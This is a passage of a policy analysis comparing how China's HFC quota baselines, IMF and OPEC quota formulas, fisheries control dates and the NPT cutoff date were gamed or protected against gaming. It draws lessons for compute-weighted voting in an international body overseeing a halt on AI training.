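The years for developed countries were over by 2016, but China's would not begin for more than three years. The Indian magazine Down To Earth printed all three baselines in its report on the deal, so any producer could read them. For China the production formula is

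baseline = (P2020 + P2021 + P2022) / 3 + 0.65 × H

where P is HFC production in each year and H is the HCFC baseline, which UNEP gives as the average of 2009 and 2010 for developing countries. Producers could still raise the first part. The second part had been fixed for years.

China's baselines were 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 905 million for consumption, according to the national plan on the government's website, 中国政府网. Hu (2023), in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*, puts the global production baseline at 2.49 billion tonnes, so about three quarters of it depended on what China reported.

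### How a Chinese factory earned its quota

The treaty binds countries, and each government decides how to hold its own companies to the limit. China's rule appears in *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft plan that its environment ministry (生态环境部) circulated in 2023. For nearly every HFC, a producer's quota in tonnes equals its average yearly output of that gas from 2020 to 2022, as checked by outside inspectors. An extra tonne made in any one of those years therefore adds a third of a tonne to the producer's quota. A plant that opened after 2022 can get quota only from another producer.

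Producers had to compete before the ministry had written this rule. They expected it because China had set quotas for HCFC production since 2013, and prices had risen when supply ran short. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reported that some companies, having learned from this, sped up construction of HFC plants to have them running before the baseline years and compete for more quota later. In 2019 alone, Chinese producers added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, used in home air conditioners, 60,000 tonnes of R125, used in refrigerant blends, and 30,000 tonnes of R134a, used mainly in cars. The amendment came into force for China only in September 2021, more than halfway through the baseline period.

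### Selling at a loss

Juhua, the largest producer, sold 45.67% more HFC refrigerant in 2020 than in 2019, at an average price 31.91% lower, according to its annual report as quoted by the financial daily 证券时报 (the Securities Times). Its revenue from these refrigerants therefore fell slightly, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Profit at Sanmei, another large producer, fell from 646 million to 222 million, and at the smaller Yonghe from 139 million to 102 million. All three companies also sell other chemicals, so refrigerants did not necessarily cause the entire fall in profits.

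The newspaper interviewed all three companies after the window closed. Producers were then quoting R32 at 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne, below the usual cost of about 18,000. A Juhua manager said the company had sacrificed profit in the contest and would end up with the most quota. A Sanmei manager asked why anyone would keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected the quota. Yonghe had stopped its R32 plant a month or two earlier because its output so far would earn it roughly enough quota.

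Yonghe's decision is especially good evidence, since a company only serving its customers would have had no reason to stop at that point. However, all three companies had an interest in telling this story to a newspaper that investors read, because a loss taken deliberately to win quota sounds better than a loss from building too many factories.

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment also wrote, in its note on the draft 2024 HFC quota plan (*《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*), that producers had kept supply ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. To avoid making the surplus worse, it held back much of the quota that came from the HCFC part of the formula. But it also described domestic and export prices as relatively stable, which is hard to reconcile with Juhua's figures for 2020. The ministry may have had the later years in mind.

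Four companies received 73% of the quota by weight, according to *三代制冷剂配额落地，行业格局显著优化* (唐 and 邢, 2024), a Tianfeng Securities report based on the ministry's January 2024 notice.

| Company | R32 | R125 | R134a | All HFCs except HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juhua | 40% | 35% | 32% | 34% |
| Sanmei | 12% | 19% | 24% | 16% |
| Sinochem Lantian | none | 16% | 27% | 13% |
| Dongyue | 20% | 9% | 3% | 10% |

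Juhua's share includes 51% of the quota of Feiyuan, a rival it agreed to buy in December 2023. The baseline years were over by then, so Juhua could no longer earn more quota, but it could buy a company that had some.

The quotas record average output, so comparing them with capacity shows how hard each company ran its plants. The next table makes this comparison, leaving out Feiyuan. Juhua's capacity comes from a stockbroker's report on the company, *巨化股份* (2022), and the industry's from 证券时报.

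| Gas | Juhua's capacity | Juhua's quota | Juhua's quota as a share of capacity | Same share for all other producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 130,000 tonnes | 83,459 tonnes | 64% | 42% |
| R125 | 50,000 tonnes | 50,055 tonnes | 100% | 36% |
| R134a | 70,000 tonnes | 60,624 tonnes | 87% | 49% |

The percentages are approximate, because capacity changed during the window and companies could make small adjustments to their quotas before the ministry issued them, but Juhua clearly ran its plants much harder than its competitors. That fits a fight for quota, but it also fits an ordinary glut, in which the lowest-cost producer keeps running while others cut back. Juhua makes many of its own raw materials, so it may well have had the lowest costs.

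### Prices after the allocation

Prices rose after the ministry divided the quota. 唐 and 邢 give the 2023 averages and the January prices below, in yuan per tonne. The February prices come from *底部反转且格局优化，制冷剂开启景气复苏周期* by 杨 and 张 (2024).

| Gas | Average, 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 22 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 14,711 | 19,000 | 21,000–25,000 |
| R125 | 25,529 | 31,500 | 38,000–45,000 |
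| R134a | 24,951 | 29,000 | 31,000–32,000 |

The price of R32 exceeded the cost of its main raw materials by an average of 1,885 yuan in 2023 and by 6,060 yuan in January. The cost of the materials barely changed, so producers kept nearly all of the price increase. The price of R143a, for which only four groups of companies hold quota, rose most steeply. Juhua quoted 19,000 yuan for it in mid-November 2023 and 40,000 in early January. The appliance industry's association, CHEAA, reports that the prices of R32 and other HFCs kept rising through 2024 and 2025.

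The R32 figures allow a rough test of whether the losses paid off. A producer that lost 4,000 to 6,000 yuan on an extra tonne gained a third of a tonne of quota a year, or one and two thirds tonnes over the five-year freeze from 2024 to 2028. To break even, it needed a profit of 2,400 to 3,600 yuan on each tonne of quota. With costs still at 18,000 yuan a tonne, it would earn 3,000 to 7,000 at the February prices but only 1,000 at the January price. Taking losses to gain quota was therefore a reasonable but uncertain bet. This calculation ignores interest and assumes that the government would keep the same allocation for five years.

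The government has since changed the quotas. The ministry issued extra R32 quota in August 2024 and proposed more for 2025 while leaving the national total unchanged, according to 李, 董 and 贾 (2024), in *2025年制冷剂配额意见稿发布，2025年HFCs生产和使用总量控制目标保持在基线值*. For 2026 it allowed 797,845 tonnes of HFCs, 7% more than in 2024, which CHEAA describes as an attempt to ease supply and steady prices. Producers that had taken losses to gain quota then had to share part of its value with their customers.

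### Overcapacity, the pandemic and the move to R32

HFC prices started to fall sharply in 2019, before the 2020 to 2022 baseline years, according to *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近* (王 and 王, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) found that Chinese companies had sold R32 in the United States below fair value between July and December 2019. Sales in 2019 could not add to a company's quota, so overcapacity must explain part of the price collapse. In 2021 the industry was using only about 45% of its capacity for the three main gases.

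Overcapacity is hard to treat as a separate cause because companies built some of the new plants to be ready for the baseline years. Nobody has measured how many they would have built anyway. China's government restricted new plants only after two of the three baseline years had passed. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* reports that the government banned new or larger plants for five HFCs, including the three main ones, from 1 January 2022, but exempted projects that had already passed environmental review. This resembled the 1987 exemption for projects that companies had already begun.

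The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the output. It reduced demand for cars and, by Juhua's account, for refrigerants generally. Lower demand would push prices down, but it would also normally reduce sales, and Juhua's rose by almost half. Some of that growth may have come from a real change in the market, as air conditioner makers moved from older gases to R32. Lower prices may have sped up that change.

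Conditions also varied between 2020 and 2022, so the popular summary that producers lost money on every tonne for three years is too simple. The broker's report on Juhua described industry-wide losses on R32 and R134a in August 2022, but the trade magazine 电器供应商情 (2022) reported strong results for the leading producers in 2021. 王 and 王 attribute a brief price recovery late in 2021 to more expensive raw materials.

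R32 averaged 14,711 yuan in 2023, only a little above the range that producers had quoted when the window closed on 31 December 2022. The large rise came when the quotas themselves began to limit supply. This delay suggests that competition for quota was not the only thing holding prices down. Overcapacity, or gas left in storage, probably kept them low in the year after the incentive to overproduce had gone.

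### The companies' race and the country's baseline

There is strong evidence that companies gamed the division of quota among them. Companies said they were doing it, the ministry agreed, and the timing of Yonghe's shutdown fits. It is much less clear how far the race raised China's national baseline. When one producer takes another's customer by undercutting it, their shares change but the national total does not. The total grows only if low prices lead to more use, more exports or more gas in storage.

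The treaty weights each gas by its warming effect, and R32 warms the climate much less per tonne than R125 or R134a. R32 therefore makes up 32% of the quota by weight but only about 12% by the treaty's measure. If a fifth of the R32 made in those years had been surplus, it would have raised China's production baseline by less than 2%. If a fifth of every HFC had been surplus, the increase would have been about 18%. No published study appears to show which is closer to the truth.

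Comparisons with other years do not settle the question either. Hu gives Chinese production in 2019 as 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the 2024 quotas imply an average of about 1.4 billion for 2020 to 2022. That would mean output fell, but Hu's figure seems to include fluorinated gases other than HFCs.

Even without any gaming, the baseline left China room to grow, which the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's* criticises. China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 85% of its baseline. The HCFC part makes up roughly a third of that baseline, more than enough to explain the gap. *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021), a report from the German-funded International Climate Initiative, calls the addition a problem because many developing countries had already cut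 their HCFCs much faster than the formula assumes.

The United States divided the same gases among its companies without letting them compete in this way. The act that required the cuts became law on 27 December 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* explains that companies active in 2021 or 2022 received allowances based on their three best years between 2011 and 2019, so a company could not raise its allowance by doubling its output in 2021.

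### Quota earns money

Of the cases here, China's baseline years are the closest to a test of a compute-weighted vote with a future reference date. Producers knew roughly what the reward would be, had more than three years' notice of the window, and could raise their output. By contrast, the companies that ordered H20s in early 2025 did not know the date or terms of the American rule, and Japan had no time to build another battleship.

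The test makes stockpiling look too easy in one way, because gas producers had half-idle factories, whereas chip makers in 2026 could not meet their existing orders. But it also overstates the difficulty of sustaining a stockpile, because a gas producer had to take new losses in each year of the window, while a chip bought at the start of a three-year averaging period would count in all three years.

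The larger difference is that a vote brings its holder no income. A tonne of quota lets its owner sell gas in a market where nobody can add supply, and the profit can repay the loss within a few years. Juhua could therefore work out a break-even price, but a finance ministry buying chips to gain votes could not. It might spend nothing, or far more than a company would.

Chinese producers also earned quota for themselves, whereas votes would go to the state. The Chinese government is the nearest equivalent here to a voting state, and the evidence does not show that it pushed producers to inflate the national baseline. It banned new plants before the last year of the window and held back quota afterwards. However, it had little need to push, since any extra gas its companies made counted towards the baseline anyway.

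## Weights set by formula: IMF quotas and OPEC oil quotas

China's refrigerant producers could raise their quotas because the quotas depended only on their own output. Votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, depend largely on members' quotas. The IMF calculates a quota share for each member from four numbers, most of which a government can hardly change on purpose. By contrast, several members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, sharply raised the oil reserves they declared in the 1980s, while members were arguing over quotas that limit how much oil each may produce.

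### How the IMF turns an economy into votes

An IMF quota is the amount a member must pay into the Fund. The IMF (2026) explains in its *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* that quotas also help determine a member's votes and how much it can borrow. The Fund measures quotas in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit based on five major currencies.

Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, of which 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). The basic votes lift Ethiopia from 0.06% of the Fund's quotas to 0.09% of its votes. Basic votes make up only about 5.5% of the total, so they help the smallest members without much affecting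 the largest. In a compute-weighted body, basic votes would give some say to states with hardly any accelerators, and other states' chip purchases could not dilute them.

The IMF's formula for calculating a member's quota share is

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, mainly for trade, and variability measures how much its foreign earnings and capital flows fluctuate. Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets that its authorities hold. According to *How member countries' quotas are determined* (2012), a copy of an IMF explainer, GDP is a blend weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at rates adjusted for price differences between countries.

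After applying the exponent, IMF staff rescale the results to add up to 100%. An exponent below 1 shifts some share from large members to small ones. Staff have also tested values of 0.925 and 0.975. In the worked example, where computing power is split 75, 15, 5 and 5, an exponent of 0.95 would cut the United States' share to about 73% and raise China's to nearly 16%. This would give China a veto under the 85% rule without any increase in its computing power.

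The IMF requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions, including changes to quotas. *Прагът от 15 процента*, a commentary on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, puts the United States' share at 16.5%, which is enough to block these decisions alone. No other country has a share close to that size.

### What more reserves would buy

Reserves are the easiest of the four variables for a government to increase, because its central bank can buy foreign currency with its own. Suppose a state holds 15% of the world's reserves and doubles them while nobody else buys. Its share of reserves rises to 30/115, or 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. But reserves have a weight of only 5% in the formula, so the state's calculated quota share rises by just 0.55 points before the exponent is applied. Under compute-weighted voting, the same doubling of computing power would add the full 11 points to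 the state's share of votes.

A state that doubles its reserves, starting from a share r of the world total, raises that share by r(1 − r)/(1 + r), which never exceeds 17.2 points. With the 5% weight, that adds at most 0.86 points to its calculated share. China had $3.44 trillion in reserves in September 2026, according to Pogled.info, so it would have to acquire another $3.44 trillion to gain less than one point. In the worked example, the chips for a Chinese veto at a 70% threshold cost no more than $339 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of gaining influence through reserves, because reserves keep much of their value and a government can spend them later, whereas chips age quickly.

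Economists usually explain large reserves by motives other than gaining IMF votes. Governments want to be able to pay for imports and foreign debts if lenders pull out, and buying foreign currency also stops their own currency from rising too far. Any extra votes would be a very small benefit by comparison.

The other variables are even harder to manipulate. Governments already have better reasons than IMF votes to raise GDP, and no finance minister would make the country's foreign earnings less stable to gain a slightly larger quota. Openness might be easier to inflate, for example by routing more trade through the country, but the extra payments would have to appear in its trading partners' statistics too.

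### Why the calculated share is not the actual share

Even a state that raised its calculated share might not receive a larger quota. Under the Diriyah principles, members should adjust quota shares using formulas "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", and should avoid excessive change for any one member in a single review. In practice, members use the formula as a starting point for negotiation.

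Actual quota shares can stay far from the formula's results for years. In 2015, IMF staff calculated that emerging and developing countries should have 48.7% of quotas. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* puts their actual voting power at 40% and their share of world GDP at 60%, and dates the last realignment of quota shares to 2010. Members could start paying in the resulting increases only after a related amendment took effect in January 2016, according to the IMF's page on quotas. A government that had built up reserves to influence that review would have waited more than five years for the votes.

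The latest completed review, the sixteenth, did not change shares. In December 2023, the Fund's governors approved a 50% increase for every member, which would raise total quotas from 476.4 billion SDRs to about 715 billion. Members still have to consent before it takes effect, and because the United States holds more than 15% of quotas, the increase can't go ahead without US consent. The Executive Board extended the deadline by six months in November 2025 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025) and later moved it to 15 November 2026. In April, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the increase.

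The governors also asked the Board to develop, by June 2025, ways of realigning shares, possibly with a new formula, the news site Context.ph reported. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Board had produced eight general principles, which the IMF's main advisory committee of ministers endorsed by consensus. Members still disagree on whether the 2008 formula is adequate. They are due to finish the next review in 2028.

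For a halt on AI training, this approach would be slow but fairly resistant to hoarding, because states would know that extra chips might gain them nothing in the next negotiation. But members whose voting shares were below what the formula gave them would lose patience, as emerging economies have at the IMF, and a halt is easier to abandon than a lender of last resort.

### OPEC's oil reserves in the 1980s

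A larger OPEC quota lets a country sell more oil. OPEC first set quotas in March 1982, dividing a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day among its members, according to Rafael Sandrea's *OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). Members often produced more than their quotas allowed, and OPEC suspended the system in 1986.

That year OPEC looked for a permanent formula and considered eight criteria: reserves, production capacity, past production, domestic consumption, production costs, dependence on oil exports, population and foreign debt. Members objected to all of them. For example, reserves were a state secret in many countries, and using capacity would favour governments rich enough to keep wells idle. Two years later, members still could not agree on how to weight the criteria, according to MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988).

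Meanwhile several members announced far larger oil reserves than they had previously reported. The figures below are in billions of barrels and come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil*, which uses US Energy Information Administration data. The last column shows each country's share of the six countries' combined reserves before and after all the increases.

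| Country | Year of increase | Before | After | Increase | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1985 | 66.7 | 92.7 | 39% | 17% to 13% |
| Iran | 1988 | 48.8 | 92.9 | 90% | 12% to 13% |
| Iraq | 1988 | 47.1 | 100.0 | 112% | 12% to 14% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1988 | 33.1 | 98.1 | 196% | 8% to 14% |
| Venezuela | 1988 | 25.0 | 56.3 | 125% | 6% to 8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1990 | 172.6 | 257.6 | 49% | 44% to 37% |

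Together these six countries added 304 billion barrels, or 77%. Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005), by Ali Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics department from 1981 to 1986, dates the increases one or two years earlier and gives smaller ones for Iran and Iraq. Its total for the five countries other than Venezuela is 237 billion barrels, compared with 273 billion in the table.

If these countries were competing for quota, they largely cancelled out each other's gains. Kuwait moved first but ended with a smaller share of the total than it began with. Saudi Arabia's share fell the most, even though it added the most barrels. Only the United Arab Emirates gained much share.

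Hussain suggests the countries wanted larger quotas, which at the time depended partly on reserves. Several facts support him. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* notes that the increases came without significant new fields and while oil prices were falling. Proven reserves normally include only oil that is worth extracting, so lower prices should have reduced them. The new figures also barely changed afterwards. Kuwait declared exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped 7.8 billion barrels in that time.

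Exploration is one rival explanation for the rise in Saudi reserves from 169 billion barrels in 1987 to 252 billion at the end of 1988. Billo (1990), in *Six OPEC Nations Have 70.5% of World's Proven Oil Reserves*, credits better technology and a larger search programme. But the new oil field he describes was discovered in June 1989, after the increase, and most of his other examples are gas. Sandrea gives the average OPEC discovery between 1997 and 2001 as 275 million barrels of oil and gas combined, so Saudi Arabia would have needed about 300 finds of that size to add 83 billion barrels.

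Another explanation, favoured by some oil analysts, is that the foreign companies that had run these fields had underreported their oil, and governments were correcting the figures. This is more plausible, especially for the largest fields. It is also compatible with a quota motive, because a government that believed its reserves were understated had little reason to correct them until it stood to gain from a higher figure.

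The strongest argument against a quota motive is that no formula ever tied quotas to reserves. OPEC set quotas by bargaining, and the sources disagree about how much reserves mattered. However, the countries could not have known in the mid-1980s that the search for a formula would fail. They could raise their declared reserves without penalty, and nobody outside could check the figures. Outside surveys repeated them. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Reserves of Crude Oil Bubble Up* reported similar increases in 1989 from a survey by the World Energy Conference.

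OPEC members eventually made reserves useless as a measure. Sandrea calculated that they reported almost five times the reserves that other producers needed for the same output, and he recommended basing quotas on production capacity. States could make a halt body's chip registry useless in the same way before any vote, if negotiators used declared holdings without inspecting them.

### How OPEC+ measures capacity now

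OPEC+, which includes OPEC's members and allies such as Russia, decided in May 2025 to measure each country's production capacity and use the results to set baselines for 2027. Members cut or increase production from these baselines. Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks* that the United Arab Emirates and Iraq had expanded their capacity and wanted larger quotas, while some African members' capacity had fallen.

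OPEC+ approved the method for setting production baselines in November 2025. It measures a country's capacity as the average crude oil output the country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Members can have their capacity reassessed every year.

The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assesses most of the members, but not Russia, Venezuela or Iran, which are under US sanctions. The alliance planned to use a non-American firm for Russia and Venezuela. Argus reported that Iran's figure would be its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that Iran relied on its own data. China would be about as unlikely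 as Russia to let an American firm count its accelerators. Two teams of inspectors could easily reach different counts, and the difference could decide a vote if a country's share were close to the level needed to block it.

Capacity is much harder to inflate on paper than reserves, but basing quotas on it gives governments a reason to build more. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that the process rewarded members that invested in production. A government can gain a larger baseline by drilling wells that the alliance will then ask it to leave partly idle. Compute-weighted voting would similarly let a state gain votes from chips it may not use for frontier training. If the 90-day rule applied to chips, a state that already had the buildings and electricity could probably install crated accelerators in time and argue that they should count.

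The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 without waiting for the results. Its capacity was about 4.85 million barrels a day but its quota was only 3.2 million, according to Outlook India's *UAE Leaving OPEC Signals Strategic Break With Saudi-Led Oil Order*. The country has since raised its output to record levels. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought the quota dispute reflected deeper political tension with Saudi Arabia. The measurement method was therefore probably not the only reason the country left.

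Consultants were supposed to finish the review by the end of September, but it ran late because the war between Iran and the United States and Israel had disrupted oil projects across the region and some members had not supplied their data, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review*. Iraq then disputed the result. The figures are in millions of barrels a day.

| Figure for Iraq, 2026 | Level |
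|---|---|
| Production limit | 4.431 |
| October production, outside sources used by OPEC | 4.491 |
| October production, as Iraq reported it | 4.888 |
| Capacity, International Energy Agency | 4.87 |
| Capacity, OPEC+ consultants | 4.92 |
| Capacity, Iraq's oil minister | 5.2 |

Asharq Al-Awsat reports the consultants' estimate, and Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity* gives the International Energy Agency's. The two estimates are close, which is good evidence that Iraq's claim was too high. Iraq's figures are higher still in other reports. UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity* puts its claimed capacity at about 6 million barrels a day, and Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026) quotes a deputy prime minister seeking a quota of 5.9 million.

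Iraq also had leverage. Earlier in the year it had threatened to leave OPEC if its figure was too low, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*, though it later withdrew the threat. The other members had good reason to take Iraq seriously after losing the United Arab Emirates. A state with many chips could put similar pressure on a census by threatening to abandon the halt.

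On 29 November, the ministers accepted the assessments as the reference for 2027 baselines but let dissatisfied members continue discussions with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed new production levels to 6 June 2027, unless they meet sooner, and did not publish the national figures, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*. Khaleej Times reported that Iraq had held up the review at the meeting.

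Many of the 17 countries with oil quotas could not use a higher target now, but a higher baseline would leave them more room to produce after the next cuts. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects the 17 to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, well under their combined target of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*. Governments may similarly compete for votes long before a resumption vote is due.

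### Over-declaring and hiding

The IMF and OPEC differ in four ways that matter for compute-weighted voting.

| | IMF quotas | OPEC reserves, 1980s | OPEC+ capacity, 2026 | Compute-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Four, with GDP at half the weight | Up to eight, never agreed | One | One |
| How far one state can move them | Doubling reserves adds under 0.9 points | As far as it chose to declare | By drilling, over several years | By buying chips, within months |
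| Who checks | IMF staff, using national statistics | Nobody | Outside consultants for most members | Undecided |
| Does the measure set the result? | No, members negotiate | No, members negotiated | No, ministers decide | Yes, if votes follow holdings |

Compute-weighted voting would combine the two features that most encourage stockpiling: votes would depend on a single variable that money can change quickly, and they would adjust automatically. Drafters could weaken this incentive by combining compute with GDP or population, as the IMF combines several variables in its quota formula. If compute had a quarter of the weight, a state with 15% of the world's compute that doubled its stock would gain about 2.8 percentage points of the vote instead of 11. But a country with most of the world's chips would then have less reason to join.

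Whether states over-report or under-report their chips also depends on what the count is for. A state has a reason to declare too many if chips earn votes, and to hide some if there is a cap on how many it may own. A halt might well include both, and each government would then have to decide whether votes or secret capacity mattered more to it.

Iraq faced a similar choice in October 2026. Its production limit gave it a reason to report less oil, and the capacity review gave it a reason to report more. It reported nearly 400,000 barrels a day more than outside sources estimated, although that put it much further over its limit. Iraq may have reported honestly, but it evidently did not expect much harm from admitting to overproduction.

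Inspectors would detect over-declaration more easily than hidden chips. A state that claimed votes for 200,000 accelerators would have to say where they were, and inspectors could go there, count them and check their serial numbers against those that other states had declared. To find hidden chips, inspectors would have to search places the state had not named.

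## Cut-off dates in fisheries and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

OPEC members could gain from raising their declared reserves in the 1980s because negotiators were still looking for a formula. A rule can remove the reward for late increases by counting only what existed on a past date, as the Montreal Protocol did with its 1986 baseline. Managers of American fisheries have used such dates for decades, usually as a warning that they may or may not act on. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has a much firmer date, which separates states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 from all others. Neither kind of date allocates votes, but both govern a status that fishers or states might otherwise have gained by acting quickly.

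### How a control date works

When managers restrict a fishery that any boat could enter, they often use past participation to decide who may stay. Some set up a catch share programme, which gives each holder an exclusive right to a portion of the total allowable catch, according to the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026). If past catch determines the portions, owners have a reason to send boats out to build a record, even when the fish alone would not pay for the trip.

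The Pacific Fishery Management Council plans the rules for fisheries in US federal waters off Washington, Oregon and California. It knew from experience that "there is often a rush to enter any fishery" for which it was writing a new plan, according to its *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024). When it began planning for tuna, billfish and sharks, it feared that boats already restricted in other fisheries would move in. It therefore announced a control date of 9 March 2000, after which new entrants might not qualify.

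A council that is considering a limit first picks a date. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that approves the councils' plans, then publishes the date in the government's official journal as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. After that, the council must draft the limit, with public comment and a supporting analysis, and the agency must approve it and issue regulations.

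Until then the date is not binding. The council may choose a different date, use none, or drop the idea. Boats that fished before the date aren't guaranteed a place either. The notice is a warning that fishing after the date may not earn a boat a place, and it deters only owners who believe it.

To get a permit to fish for sardine, mackerel and similar species off California south of Point Arena, a vessel must have landed at least 100 tonnes of these fish between 1 January 1993 and 5 November 1997. The government published this rule in December 1999, two years after the period ended. A boat that started fishing in 1998 could not qualify however much it caught. Landing more than 100 tonnes did not strengthen a boat's claim to a permit, whereas under a compute-weighted vote, extra chips would keep adding voting weight.

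Cut-off dates can also protect people who are already ahead. In 2000 the Pacific council proposed limiting each owner to three permits for catching sablefish with fixed gear. Anyone who held more than three on 1 November 2000 could keep them but not add to them. The exemption avoided a fight with the largest owners and left them with more permits than any newcomer could own.

### Dates that moved

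Councils sometimes set the date on or after the day the notice is published. *Control Dates Established by the Gulf of Mexico, South Atlantic* (2011) lists 27 dates that three southeastern councils set between 1990 and 2010. Sixteen fell before the notice was published, ten on the same day and one sixteen days later. The longest gap was for king mackerel in the South Atlantic, where a notice published in December 2006 set a date of June 2004. According to the Federal Register (2012), the council responsible for Alaska announced on 26 December 2012 that trawlers' catch in the central Gulf of Alaska after 31 December might not count.

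A few days' notice leaves owners little time to build a record, but with a gap of two and a half years, some may have invested in good faith before they heard of the date. Councils often choose the date at a meeting and publish it months later, so people who follow the meetings find out first.

At least ten of the 27 dates cover a fishery that already had one. The table shows the clearest cases in the South Atlantic.

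| Fishery | First control date | Later control dates |
|---|---|---|
| Snapper and grouper | July 1991 | October 2005, September 2010 |
| Golden crab | April 1995 | December 2010 |
| Charter boats and headboats | November 1998 | March 2007 |
| Dolphinfish and wahoo | May 1999 | December 2007 |
| Shrimp | September 2000 | December 2003 |

A later date does not always mean that the council abandoned the earlier one. The 2005 date for snapper and grouper was for an additional programme, so the council may already have used the first date. Other dates became inactive. *Control Dates for Northeast Fisheries* (2015) lists a 1999 date for scallop and groundfish boats and a 2002 date for hagfish, both marked as having no action underway in January 2015.

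The groundfish fishery off the Pacific coast is the best case for studying a cut-off date that was later changed. In November 1999 the Pacific council announced a control date of 5 November for the open-access part of the fishery, which boats could fish without a limited entry permit. The aim was to discourage new entry and "increased fishing effort based on economic speculation", and the council warned that boats arriving later might face different restrictions. Almost seven years later it was only beginning to develop the limits, and it announced a new control date of 13 September 2006 for the same reason.

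An owner who stayed out in 2000 because of the first notice would have missed the second notice's later cut-off, while one who ignored the first notice and started fishing would have met it. The council had not promised to credit fishing between the two dates, but it had removed the clearest reason to think it would not. Anyone watching could reasonably have concluded that a control date was worth ignoring.

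It is unknown whether fishers concluded that. The councils' lists give dates and reasons, but no counts of vessels or landings before and after a notice. They also can't show how many boats a notice kept out, since that would require knowing how many would have come without it. The councils' repeated use of notices suggests that they considered them useful, though a notice takes so little effort to issue that even a weak effect would justify one.

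The closest equivalent for compute-weighted voting would be a public statement by the negotiating states, before they agree on anything else, that chips acquired after a certain day might not earn votes. The statement would need no treaty, and it would reduce the expected return on hoarding during the talks. Governments would take it less seriously if negotiators had already moved the date once. Governments would also have to prove later what they held on that day, since inspectors can't check past holdings directly. The Pacific council advises fishers to keep records of their participation for this reason, and a chip registry would similarly depend on invoices, customs records and serial numbers.

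### How the nuclear treaty got its date

A fisheries council can impose a cut-off date on boat owners who object to it, but a treaty binds only the states that join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore the harder test of a cut-off date.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire such weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, and they accept international inspection.

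The first drafts of the treaty specified no cut-off date, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* by Shaker (1980), who took part in the negotiations as an Egyptian delegate. The American draft of August 1965 defined a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons on a date that the drafters left blank, and the revision of March 1966 kept the blank. The Soviet draft of September 1965 referred to states "possessing" nuclear weapons and mentioned no date.

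In 1966 the British delegate pointed out that the Soviet wording had no base date, so a state could delay ratifying the treaty until it had built its own bomb, and then join as a nuclear power. A body that weighted votes by compute and measured each member's holdings on the day it joined would create the same incentive to delay, though acquiring chips takes months and building a first nuclear weapon takes years.

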